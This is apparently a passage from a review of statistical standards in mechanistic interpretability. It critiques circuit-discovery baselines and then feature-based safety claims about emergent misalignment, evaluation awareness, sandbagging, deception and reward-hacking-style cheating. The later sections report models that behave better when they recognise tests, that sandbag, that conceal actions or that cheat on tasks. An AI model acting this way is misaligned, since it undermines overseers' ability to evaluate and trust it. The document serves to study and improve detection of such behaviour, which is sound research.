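How researchers draw the random edges matters as much as how many they draw. In GPT-2 small, 157 of the 32,491 edges lead into the output, so about 62% of sets of 100 edges picked uniformly at random contain none of them. Those sets cannot affect the prediction, and almost any connected circuit would beat them. Researchers can avoid this problem by building random circuits from complete paths or by matching other properties of the selected circuit. Li and colleagues matched random sets of attention heads to their selected sets by number and layer. Ablating the selected heads removed 66% to 92% of the model's response to the number of Bs, while ablating the random heads removed 2% to 7%.

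Only the discovered circuit has been through a search, and matching doesn't correct for that, so Li and colleagues also repeated their search on swapped labels. An older alternative is to search a scrambled model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a search that tests edges one at a time and removes those whose absence hardly changes the output. The researchers also ran searches on "reset networks", made by shuffling the weights within each layer, which destroys the behaviour but keeps the typical size of the activations. A search that still finds a working circuit there will probably include spurious parts in a normal model too. The p-values in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* are based on the same idea.

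*InterpBench* (2024) provides networks with known circuits and fairly realistic weights, so researchers can check whether a test accepts true circuits and rejects false ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses network verification to prove that a circuit stays faithful to the model over a continuous range of inputs and replacement values, not just sampled ones. Anani and colleagues point out that exact verifiers restrict such guarantees to small models.

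### 15,840 ways to find one circuit

None of these tests measures how much a circuit depends on the analyst. Mahale measured this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using a preregistered plan. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would write an incompatible one.

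Mahale combined different search objectives, replacement values, types of corrupted prompt, metrics, thresholds, prompt wordings and prompt samples, taking every option from published software. This produced 15,840 specifications, of which 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, such as "late layers, sparse". If $n_c$ of the *N* specifications lead to statement *c*, the share of pairs that disagree is

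$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Of all pairs of specifications, 73.2% led to different statements about the behaviour. The most common statement, from 41% of the specifications, attributes the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, attributes it to late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. The choice of metric had the most influence, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when the metric was fixed.

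Mahale's comparison with random circuits shows that a baseline can easily mislead. Mahale ran random circuits of the same sizes through the same program. Over all pairs, the random circuits disagreed *less* than the discovered ones, which would suggest that the search is worse than chance. The disagreement rates by size show why this comparison is misleading.

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
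|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs, any sizes | 7,561 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Only pairs of equal size | 7,561 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

A random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks, so it always leads to the same statement. Such circuits make up 45% of the random pool, and their agreement provides no information about the model. Comparing only circuits of equal size reverses the result, with 0.27 for discovered circuits and 0.42 for random ones.

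The corrected figures also need care, because the advantage of the discovered circuits comes mostly from circuits with 10 edges. These supply 53% of the equal-size pairs. Circuits with 10,000 edges supply another 36%, but at that size neither kind ever disagrees.

Those smallest circuits make up a third of the total, but their accuracy on a choice between two names is about 51%, no better than guessing. An analyst who checked whether they could do the task would not have reported them. They probably got through because the filtering was uneven. Mahale's threshold rule discarded 52% of all specifications, but it discarded 78% of those using a metric called sufficiency and only 0.3% of those using one called comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness usually measures the damage from removing a circuit, and removing ten important edges can do a lot of damage even if those ten can't do the task alone.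 The 73.2% therefore probably overstates how much careful analysts would disagree.

Mahale acknowledges the discards and the other main limit, that the study covers one model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160M was planned but had not been run when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Many circuits, one mechanism?

Two circuits with few edges in common could still each capture part of the same computation. Makou and colleagues make the best case for this. In their task, the model is given a short random sequence of words, then some other words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to continue it by copying the next word. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The average Jaccard index between bands fell from 0.76 in the smallest model to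 0.37 in the largest, which might suggest that the model copies rare and common words differently.

To test this, Makou and colleagues started from the edges shared by all five conditions and added the edges found for only one band. In Pythia-410M, this raised accuracy by 45 percentage points on that band and by an average of 43 points on the other conditions. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 2 points. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the gap between the shared core and the full circuit. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

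To check that the transfer test could fail, they also trained small models on a task with two known mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt told the model either to copy from the prompt or to ignore it and use a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components in six models. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other (−6%, compared with 81% to 97% for word frequency).

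In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that a model has several distinct mechanisms for one task, all active at once. They penalised an optimiser for reusing edges and found two circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both were 100% accurate but shared only 96 edges. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 runs with the penalty.

The measurements suggest that the small overlap matters a great deal. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the rest of the model interferes with the second one. In both cases, the second circuit is not an independent route that keeps working in the full model. The 11 recurring edges are also far more than chance would produce, since 20 random circuits of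 this size would have practically no edges in common. Those 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues then reduced the core to three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%. They point out that none of the three is indispensable, since removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy above 99%, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. However, they found working circuits without the three edges when they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks. Caution is also needed because an optimiser with more than 32,000 edges to switch on or off may build a route that the full model never uses.

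*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct search for substitutes, using GPT-2's handling of living and non-living things. After the 32 top-ranked edges of a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.86 were removed from the model, the best circuit a new search could find had a faithfulness of 0.02.

### Telling the two readings apart

Mahale rejects the idea of one mechanism because the circuits succeed on different prompts. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

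$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of prompts on which both circuits are right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015. For circuits that merely guess, this is what anyone would expect, so it can't show that several *working* mechanisms exist. Kappa stayed below 0.05 for larger and more accurate circuits too, which is better evidence for Mahale's reading.

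Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the four larger models. Two circuits with accuracy *a* and unrelated errors would agree on $a^2 + (1-a)^2$ of prompts. The circuits' average accuracy ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, so unrelated errors would produce agreement of 79% to 92%. The reported agreement is about the same, so it is not strong support for the opposite reading.

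Another test swapped activations between prompts from different frequency bands. In the larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time. But most of these swaps took place near the last layer, where the activation may already contain the answer. If it does, the swap would work regardless of how the model found that answer.

The transfer results are much harder to dismiss. The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Makou and colleagues kept the search fixed, changed only the words, and chose thresholds that gave working circuits. Mahale varied the search, using only objectives based on attribution. When Makou and colleagues tried such a method at the same circuit sizes, its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. Some of the disagreement Mahale found may therefore come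 from circuits that don't work.

To decide between the readings, a study would first need to drop every circuit that fails on the prompts used to find it, because transfer is hard to interpret otherwise. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on one variant of the indirect-object task had a faithfulness of 0.07 on that variant, while a circuit found on prompts with letters instead of names scored 0.42 on the same variant.

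The researchers would then remove only the edges unique to one circuit. If the circuits are separate mechanisms, the other circuit should still produce the behaviour. They could also write prompts on which the two supposed mechanisms would give different answers, as Makou and colleagues did with their cue. If the circuits instead describe one computation, they should give the same answers on these prompts and make the same mistakes more often than chance predicts. It is not yet known whether circuits of SAE features would behave like circuits of heads.

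### What beating a random circuit of equal size establishes

If a circuit retains more of the behaviour than nearly all random circuits of its size, then its size alone does not explain its performance on the prompts, replacement values and metric tested. Without this comparison, a large circuit might score well only because most sets of that many edges would.

Beating random circuits doesn't show that a circuit is unique. All 75 of Makou and colleagues' copying circuits beat 100 random circuits each, although many shared less than half of their edges. Li and colleagues give the same caution about their much stricter test, which uses repeated searches. Beating random circuits also doesn't show what the circuit computes, since a circuit that only helps to write the answer could beat them just as easily.

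Most importantly, when a circuit beats random circuits, we learn little about its individual components. The greater-than circuit easily beat random circuits, yet Shi and colleagues could remove about half of its edges without making it less faithful. A circuit with 20 essential edges and 20 useless ones would also beat random circuits, because a random set of 40 edges has almost no chance of containing the essential 20.

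To support all 20 parts of a circuit, researchers have to test each one. The null hypothesis should be that the part is irrelevant, so that a lack of data counts against the circuit. With a Bonferroni correction, each part needs a p-value of at most 0.0025. By the counting formula for random baselines, reaching that threshold requires comparing the part with at least 399 irrelevant edges, all of which must matter less than the part being tested.

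## Claims about deception, misalignment and awareness of being tested

Most published claims about safety-relevant behaviour concern single features or short lists, so they don't require proof of a whole circuit. But a mistake matters more than it would on a test task, because a developer may rely on such a claim when deciding whether to release a model.

### OpenAI's "provocative" feature

Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied two OpenAI models. One had received extra training on inaccurate health information and then misbehaved on unrelated topics too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they compared two sets of 100 features. The first set had the highest paired attribution, based on 35 pairs of completions for the misaligned model and 148 for the other. The second set had the largest differences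 in activation between the model being studied and a separate, well-behaved one.

They then steered with each feature separately, subtracting it from the misbehaving model to see whether the behaviour weakened and adding it to the well-behaved model to see whether the behaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the new completions. In both studies, more features from the attribution list than from the activation list changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

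The steering tests are much better evidence than the ranking alone. Steering produces fresh completions, and half of the tests used a different model, so there is no particular reason to expect a feature that scored high by luck in the 35 pairs to succeed. The charts also mark the typical range of effects for random features. If that range covers 95% of random features, about five of 100 useless features would fall outside it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say that "many" features were effective, and if 30 fell outside the range, about 25 of them would probably be better than random.

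The strongest feature should face the *largest* effect among 100 random features, which would usually lie outside a 95% range by luck alone.

The feature ranked first on both attribution lists also had the largest effect of any listed feature when added to the well-behaved model. It raised misalignment by 53% and undue agreement by 40% (presumably percentage points). The winner's curse probably inflates these figures. If each effect were estimated from 200 completions, half of them misaligned, the standard error would be 3.5 percentage points. Among 100 features with the same true effect, the largest measured effect would then be about 9 points too high.

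The true bias is probably smaller here, because a feature with a much larger effect than the others would still come out largest despite the errors. This feature had also ranked first by attribution before any steering. If attribution rank and steering effect were unrelated, the top-ranked of 100 features would have only a 1 in 100 chance of having the largest steering effect, but it had the largest effect in both studies.

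The feature's label is less certain than the effect of steering with it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the feature "provocative" because it promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable" and fires most on long political arguments. GPT-5 described the steered completions as aggressive and incendiary. A grader may mark such text as misaligned largely because of its tone, but a model trained on bad health advice can give harmful answers in a calm tone. Checking whether the feature also makes calm answers less accurate would help separate tone from misalignment.

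Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report how many random features they steered with or whether they matched these features to the selected ones. They also don't report a label-shuffling test, a correction for the size of the search, separate prompts for steering, or a search in a second SAE. They could run the label-shuffling test on the paired scores they already have.

### One thousand features that weakened

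OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a companion study from the same month, looked for features that protect against misalignment. It used an SAE with two million features, trained on the base version of GPT-4o, and selected the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. It then added each feature back to the misaligned models at a fixed strength of 0.4 times the typical length of the activation vector.

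The feature whose activation had fallen most was also the best at restoring good behaviour. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherent output below 1% in every misaligned model. The feature fires most strongly at the start of the assistant's reply, and OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. If the size of the fall were unrelated to the steering effect, the chance of the same feature ranking first on both would be one in 1,000. The low rate of incoherent output also makes it unlikely that steering reduced misalignment by damaging the model generally.

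The evidence for the other nine of the ten strongest features is weaker. They include features for sad news and for quotations in official announcements, and all nine made the output less coherent. When features are ranked by how much their activation fell, these nine rank between 66 and 950, with an average of 385. The average of nine ranks drawn at random from 1,000 would be about 500, with a standard deviation of 96, so these nine could easily be a random draw. Features from outside the 1,000 might have worked equally well.

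A comparison with random features would settle this, but the write-up doesn't mention one. The comparison is especially important here because training on bad advice may leave a model in a fragile state that many disturbances could undo. Also, if 1,000 features were equally strong, the one with the largest measured effect would appear about 3.2 standard errors stronger than it is. With 100 features, the overestimate would be about 2.5 standard errors.

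### Awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, describes an attempt to measure this by steering. Anthropic trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. Among the features that had strengthened most on misalignment tests, the researchers picked four that seemed relevant:

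- fake or suspicious content
- fictional content
- machine-generated text
- rationalism and AI safety

They found six more SAE features by ad hoc methods, such as looking at which features were active when the model wrote that it was being tested. They also made four contrast vectors by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another, for example "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".

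The main test used 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said in over 80% of them that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made such remarks less common. Subtracting some of them also led to misaligned actions, mostly in 5% of scenarios or fewer and at most in 8% to 9%. Steering with ten random SAE features of the same length reduced the remarks less and caused no misaligned actions.

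That control rules out the simplest objection, that any push of this size makes the model misbehave. Its statistical strength depends on how many of the selected vectors had an effect. If all 24 vectors were interchangeable, the most harmful one would be among the 14 selected ones 58% of the time, so the maximum of 8% to 9% is weak evidence. If *k* of the 24 vectors cause misaligned actions, the chance that all *k* are among the selected ones is

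$$\binom{14}{k}\Big/\binom{24}{k},$$

which is 9% for four vectors, 5% for five and 1% for seven. Ten random features are also few. Even if a quarter of all SAE features caused misaligned actions at this strength, all ten would come out clean about 6% of the time.

The control may also be biased towards the selected features. Anthropic tuned the steering strength ad hoc to get the largest visible effects without badly degrading the output, then gave the random feature vectors the same length. The contrast vectors had different lengths, so the random features are not a matched control for them.

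Anthropic's own lists included features that could have served as a stricter control. The ten features that strengthened most on the honeypot prompts include ones for fragments of words, colons in structured data and JavaScript code. These are active on the same prompts and changed during the same training, but have no obvious connection with being tested. Steering against them would show whether the effect of steering depends on what a feature is labelled as representing.

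Results on other tests were mixed. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, or one to a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. In 50 longer conversations run by an automated auditor, the strongest vectors increased concerning behaviour significantly more than random features did.

Anthropic also checked whether four of the features mattered without steering, using 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features' activations predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but only weakly, so they explain little of why the model misbehaves in some runs and not others.

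### Is it awareness or suspicion?

Anthropic concedes that its vectors might mix awareness of tests with a tendency to behave well, but considers this unlikely because neither the features nor the contrast prompts seem to refer to good or bad behaviour. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Tim Hua, a researcher who works on similar steering methods, suggests instead that the feature for fake or suspicious content may make the model distrust the user and refuse more often, without making it think it is being tested. This would fit the misbehaviour Anthropic mostly saw, which was following harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

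One could check this by steering against the feature on prompts where suspicion is justified but a test is unlikely, such as an ordinary phishing email. If the model became more gullible there too, that would support Hua's explanation.

Hua also asks what fraction of *all* the features that might relate to evaluation strengthened during training, which is a question about multiple comparisons. An SAE with a million features may contain hundreds for fiction, fakery, exams and simulations, and some will strengthen in any training run. Finding four that strengthened is much stronger evidence if there were ten such features than if there were 400.

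In Claude Opus 4.5, the next model Hua discusses, steering again reduced remarks about being tested, but this time it had little effect on misaligned actions. The models may differ because Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling the honeypots.

Neither experiment could show whether steering made the model behave as it would in real use, because nobody knows how it would have behaved. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, avoided this problem by training a model to write type hints (notes in Python code about the kind of data a function takes) only during evaluation, so the correct behaviour in deployment is known. They built the steering vector from the model as it was before this training, so the vector can't have picked up the planted behaviour by accident. Steering with it still made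 the trained model act as if deployed.

### Test awareness in later system cards

Analyses of model internals are now a regular part of Anthropic's safety reports. The card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring and inhibiting unspoken awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 discusses such analyses under the reliability of the alignment assessment, so an error in them would affect confidence in the other results. Each new model needs its own random-feature control because the same steering strength may disrupt one model but not another.

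For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports a different measure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of test awareness seem connected to a concrete choice the model made. 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no information about how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

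The 43% also needs a baseline. Running the same investigator and judge on transcripts of ordinary use, where no test is taking place, would show how often they find test awareness anyway. The 43% would be much weaker evidence of test awareness if that rate were 30% than if it were 1%.

The effect can be measured directly, without features. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice chose the line because it had been the most telling in an earlier experiment, but that experiment didn't include Fable 5.2, so the choice shouldn't inflate Fable 5.2's result. The comparison covers a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

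### Sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill from evaluators. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that steering Llama-3.3-70B with evaluation-related SAE features could "partially uncover" sandbagging. Claims like this need random controls, because adding random noise to a model's weights can also restore some of the hidden performance.

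*Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* made that comparison on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, but used a single direction in the activations rather than SAE features. The direction was the average difference between prompts presented as an evaluation and the same prompts presented as real use. Both versions had the same format, so the direction could not just be detecting exam-like formatting.

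At layer 24, the direction scored 0.99 at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt on familiar wordings (guessing scores 0.5). On new wordings it scored 0.64, about the same as the study's null baselines, while the direction at layer 12 still scored 0.90. Choosing the layer by its score on familiar wordings would have selected a direction that responded to particular phrases.

The study set its criteria before steering. To count as a cause of sandbagging, the direction had to change accuracy by at least five percentage points, with the expected sign, and beat 24 random directions of the same length. At layer 12, accuracy changed by 1.8 points. The p-value was 0.20, so by the counting formula, four of the 24 random directions did at least as well.

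At layer 24, accuracy changed by 11.3 points, but with the opposite sign to the one predicted, and the p-value was 1.0. Without that prediction and the comparison with random directions, the change could easily have been mistaken for a discovery.

The null result has limits. The steering was so weak that it hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts, so stronger steering might still have worked. The model also sandbagged only because it was instructed to.

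The study also found that two methods of deciding which questions the model was sandbagging on agreed on only 82 of 153. Either method might therefore be a poor standard for judging a "sandbagging feature".

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examined the most active features in models that sandbag on purpose. These included features for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which were less prominent in the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B. One feature, labelled as the assistant admitting it may be wrong, was significantly more active on evaluations than on ordinary chat.

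The comparison with chat is weak, because evaluations are also harder and more technical. The study also makes a better comparison, with the same model after a password had unlocked its full abilities, which keeps the questions fixed. The feature's rise was especially clear there. But a model that gives wrong answers may activate features for error whether or not it errs on purpose. The researchers call such features "potentially" related to sandbagging and leave steering and ablation to future work.

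### Features labelled "deception"

Some studies select features by their effect from the start. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) gave a model a secret key and counted an answer as deceptive if it didn't reveal the key. The study steered features up or down and kept every feature that flipped an answer, which gave 112 "deception features".

A single flip is weak evidence. If 1% of irrelevant features flip an answer when steered, just by disturbing the model, testing 10,000 features will produce about 100 false "deception features". Steering down was also extreme, because it subtracted five times the feature's activation and left it at minus four times its original value. A feature with a ReLU never takes negative values on its own. The definition of deception adds a confound. A model can keep a secret by openly refusing to reveal it, so a feature for refusal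 or confidentiality would pass this test.

The study then compared the ten most frequent of these features with 100 random groups of ten drawn from the other 102 selected features. This comparison can show whether the top ten differ from the rest of the list, but testing whether the list as a whole is better than chance would require random groups from the full dictionary.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports the opposite failure, in which obvious cases of lying did not activate the features labelled as deception. Its researchers used SAEs for Google's Gemma models to analyse examples of insider trading and a game that rewards lying. They also selected over 100 features by hand for steering experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, including ones for dishonesty, scheming and hidden agendas. The best steering result would need a correction for the number of candidates. The labelled features' failure to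 activate needs no such correction. The models may still have an internal sign of lying, because the labels may be wrong or the signal may be spread over features with other names.

### Replicating feature steering on Llama 3.1

Labels and steering effects are also less stable than the best-known demonstrations suggest. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the main results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* with public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. They extracted features and steered with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart.

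A researcher who tries four layers, five strengths and five prompts for one feature has 100 chances to find a convincing example. The results from Ronge and colleagues show why researchers who make a safety claim should also report the settings that failed, but they don't refute the original study, which used a different model.

### Emotions or situations in Claude Mythos Preview

Researchers can accept the same measurements and still disagree about what a direction represents. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined misaligned episodes using SAE features, a tool that describes activations in words, and emotion vectors. Researchers had derived such vectors from stories about 171 human emotions. Activation of the "desperation" vector rose while the model was failing at a task and fell once the model found a way to cheat. In another set of episodes, steering towards positive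 emotions made destructive actions more common.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may track situations rather than emotions. A model with no way to finish its task is in a situation people would call desperate, so the desperation vector's activation would rise even if nothing like desperation drove the cheating. This would be the same kind of confound as the word "wait" in the search for reasoning features. In support, Peiris notes that steering an earlier model towards desperation increased cheating but left no sign of desperation in the text.

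There are reported results for SAE features, but not for emotion vectors, in the card's two clearest cases of deliberate concealment. Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to these cases. If the SAE features for concealment are strongly active but the emotion vectors show little change, monitoring emotions would miss this kind of misbehaviour.

A fair version of that test would choose the SAE features using one set of concealment episodes, then compare them with the 171 vectors on a different set. If researchers chose the features because they were active in these two episodes, those features are bound to look more active than vectors fixed in advance.

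Peiris also suggests measuring the angles between the concealment features and the emotion vectors. Anthropic did this for a feature representing risky code. The ten nearest emotion vectors, all for negative, agitated emotions, had cosine similarities of about 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for less than 2% of its squared length. The ten nearest of 171 vectors will be somewhat close to any direction, so this figure also needs to be compared with the same figure for random features.

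### The costs of the two errors

A mislabeled safety feature does the most harm when people treat its failure to fire as evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model commits sabotage, and it monitors a feature that fires for 90% of such models and has no false positives. If the feature doesn't fire, the chance of sabotage falls to about 1%. If the feature has nothing to do with sabotage and never fires, the chance is still 10%. If the team is only 50% sure that the feature tracks sabotage, its estimate should fall to about 6%, so taking the label for granted would understate the risk about fivefold.

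Missing a real feature can be just as serious. When a rare behaviour has only a few dozen examples, a strict correction will remove most of the relevant features. A short top-k list has the same effect. Anthropic reported that no features for deception or secrecy appeared among those that changed during the training of Sonnet 4.5, but warned that this was far from conclusive. The published lists contain the ten largest increases on each dataset, averaged over tokens, from an SAE with at least a million features. A deception feature that fires on only a few decisive tokens could easily be missing from such a list.

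The right threshold depends on how the results will be used. If they will guide another experiment, a false lead wastes only some compute and a researcher's time, so a false discovery rate of 20% or even 50% may be reasonable. In the invented example with 30,000 features, a feature at rank 100 has about a one-in-twelve chance of being relevant, but checking it is still worthwhile if finding a relevant feature is worth more than the effort of twelve checks. A claim that a model is safe, or that a monitor works, should rest only on features that have passed strict tests on new data. Researchers can keep both a long list of leads and a short list of features that passed these tests, as long as they don't present the leads as tested findings.

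If a search finds nothing, the researchers can train a copy of the model to have a known hidden behaviour, as Hua and colleagues did, and check whether the same search finds the features behind it.

### What a claim should report

A paper or system card that says a feature drives a safety-relevant behaviour should state:

- **The size of the search:** how many features, layers, scores and steering strengths the researchers tried, including those that failed.
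- **The random controls:** how many random features they used, how they matched them, and the largest effect among them as well as the typical one.
- **The result with shuffled labels**, after repeating every step of the selection that used the labels.
- **The effect on new prompts** from different templates, with a confidence interval, at a strength chosen beforehand.
- **The evidence for the label:** what the feature does on texts that contain the behaviour without its usual cues, and on texts that contain the cues without the behaviour.
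- **Side effects**, such as incoherent text or lower accuracy on unrelated tasks.
- **Stability:** how often the feature returns with other prompts and in a retrained SAE.
- **For a null result, the smallest effect the search could have detected**, and whether it found a behaviour that the researchers had planted.
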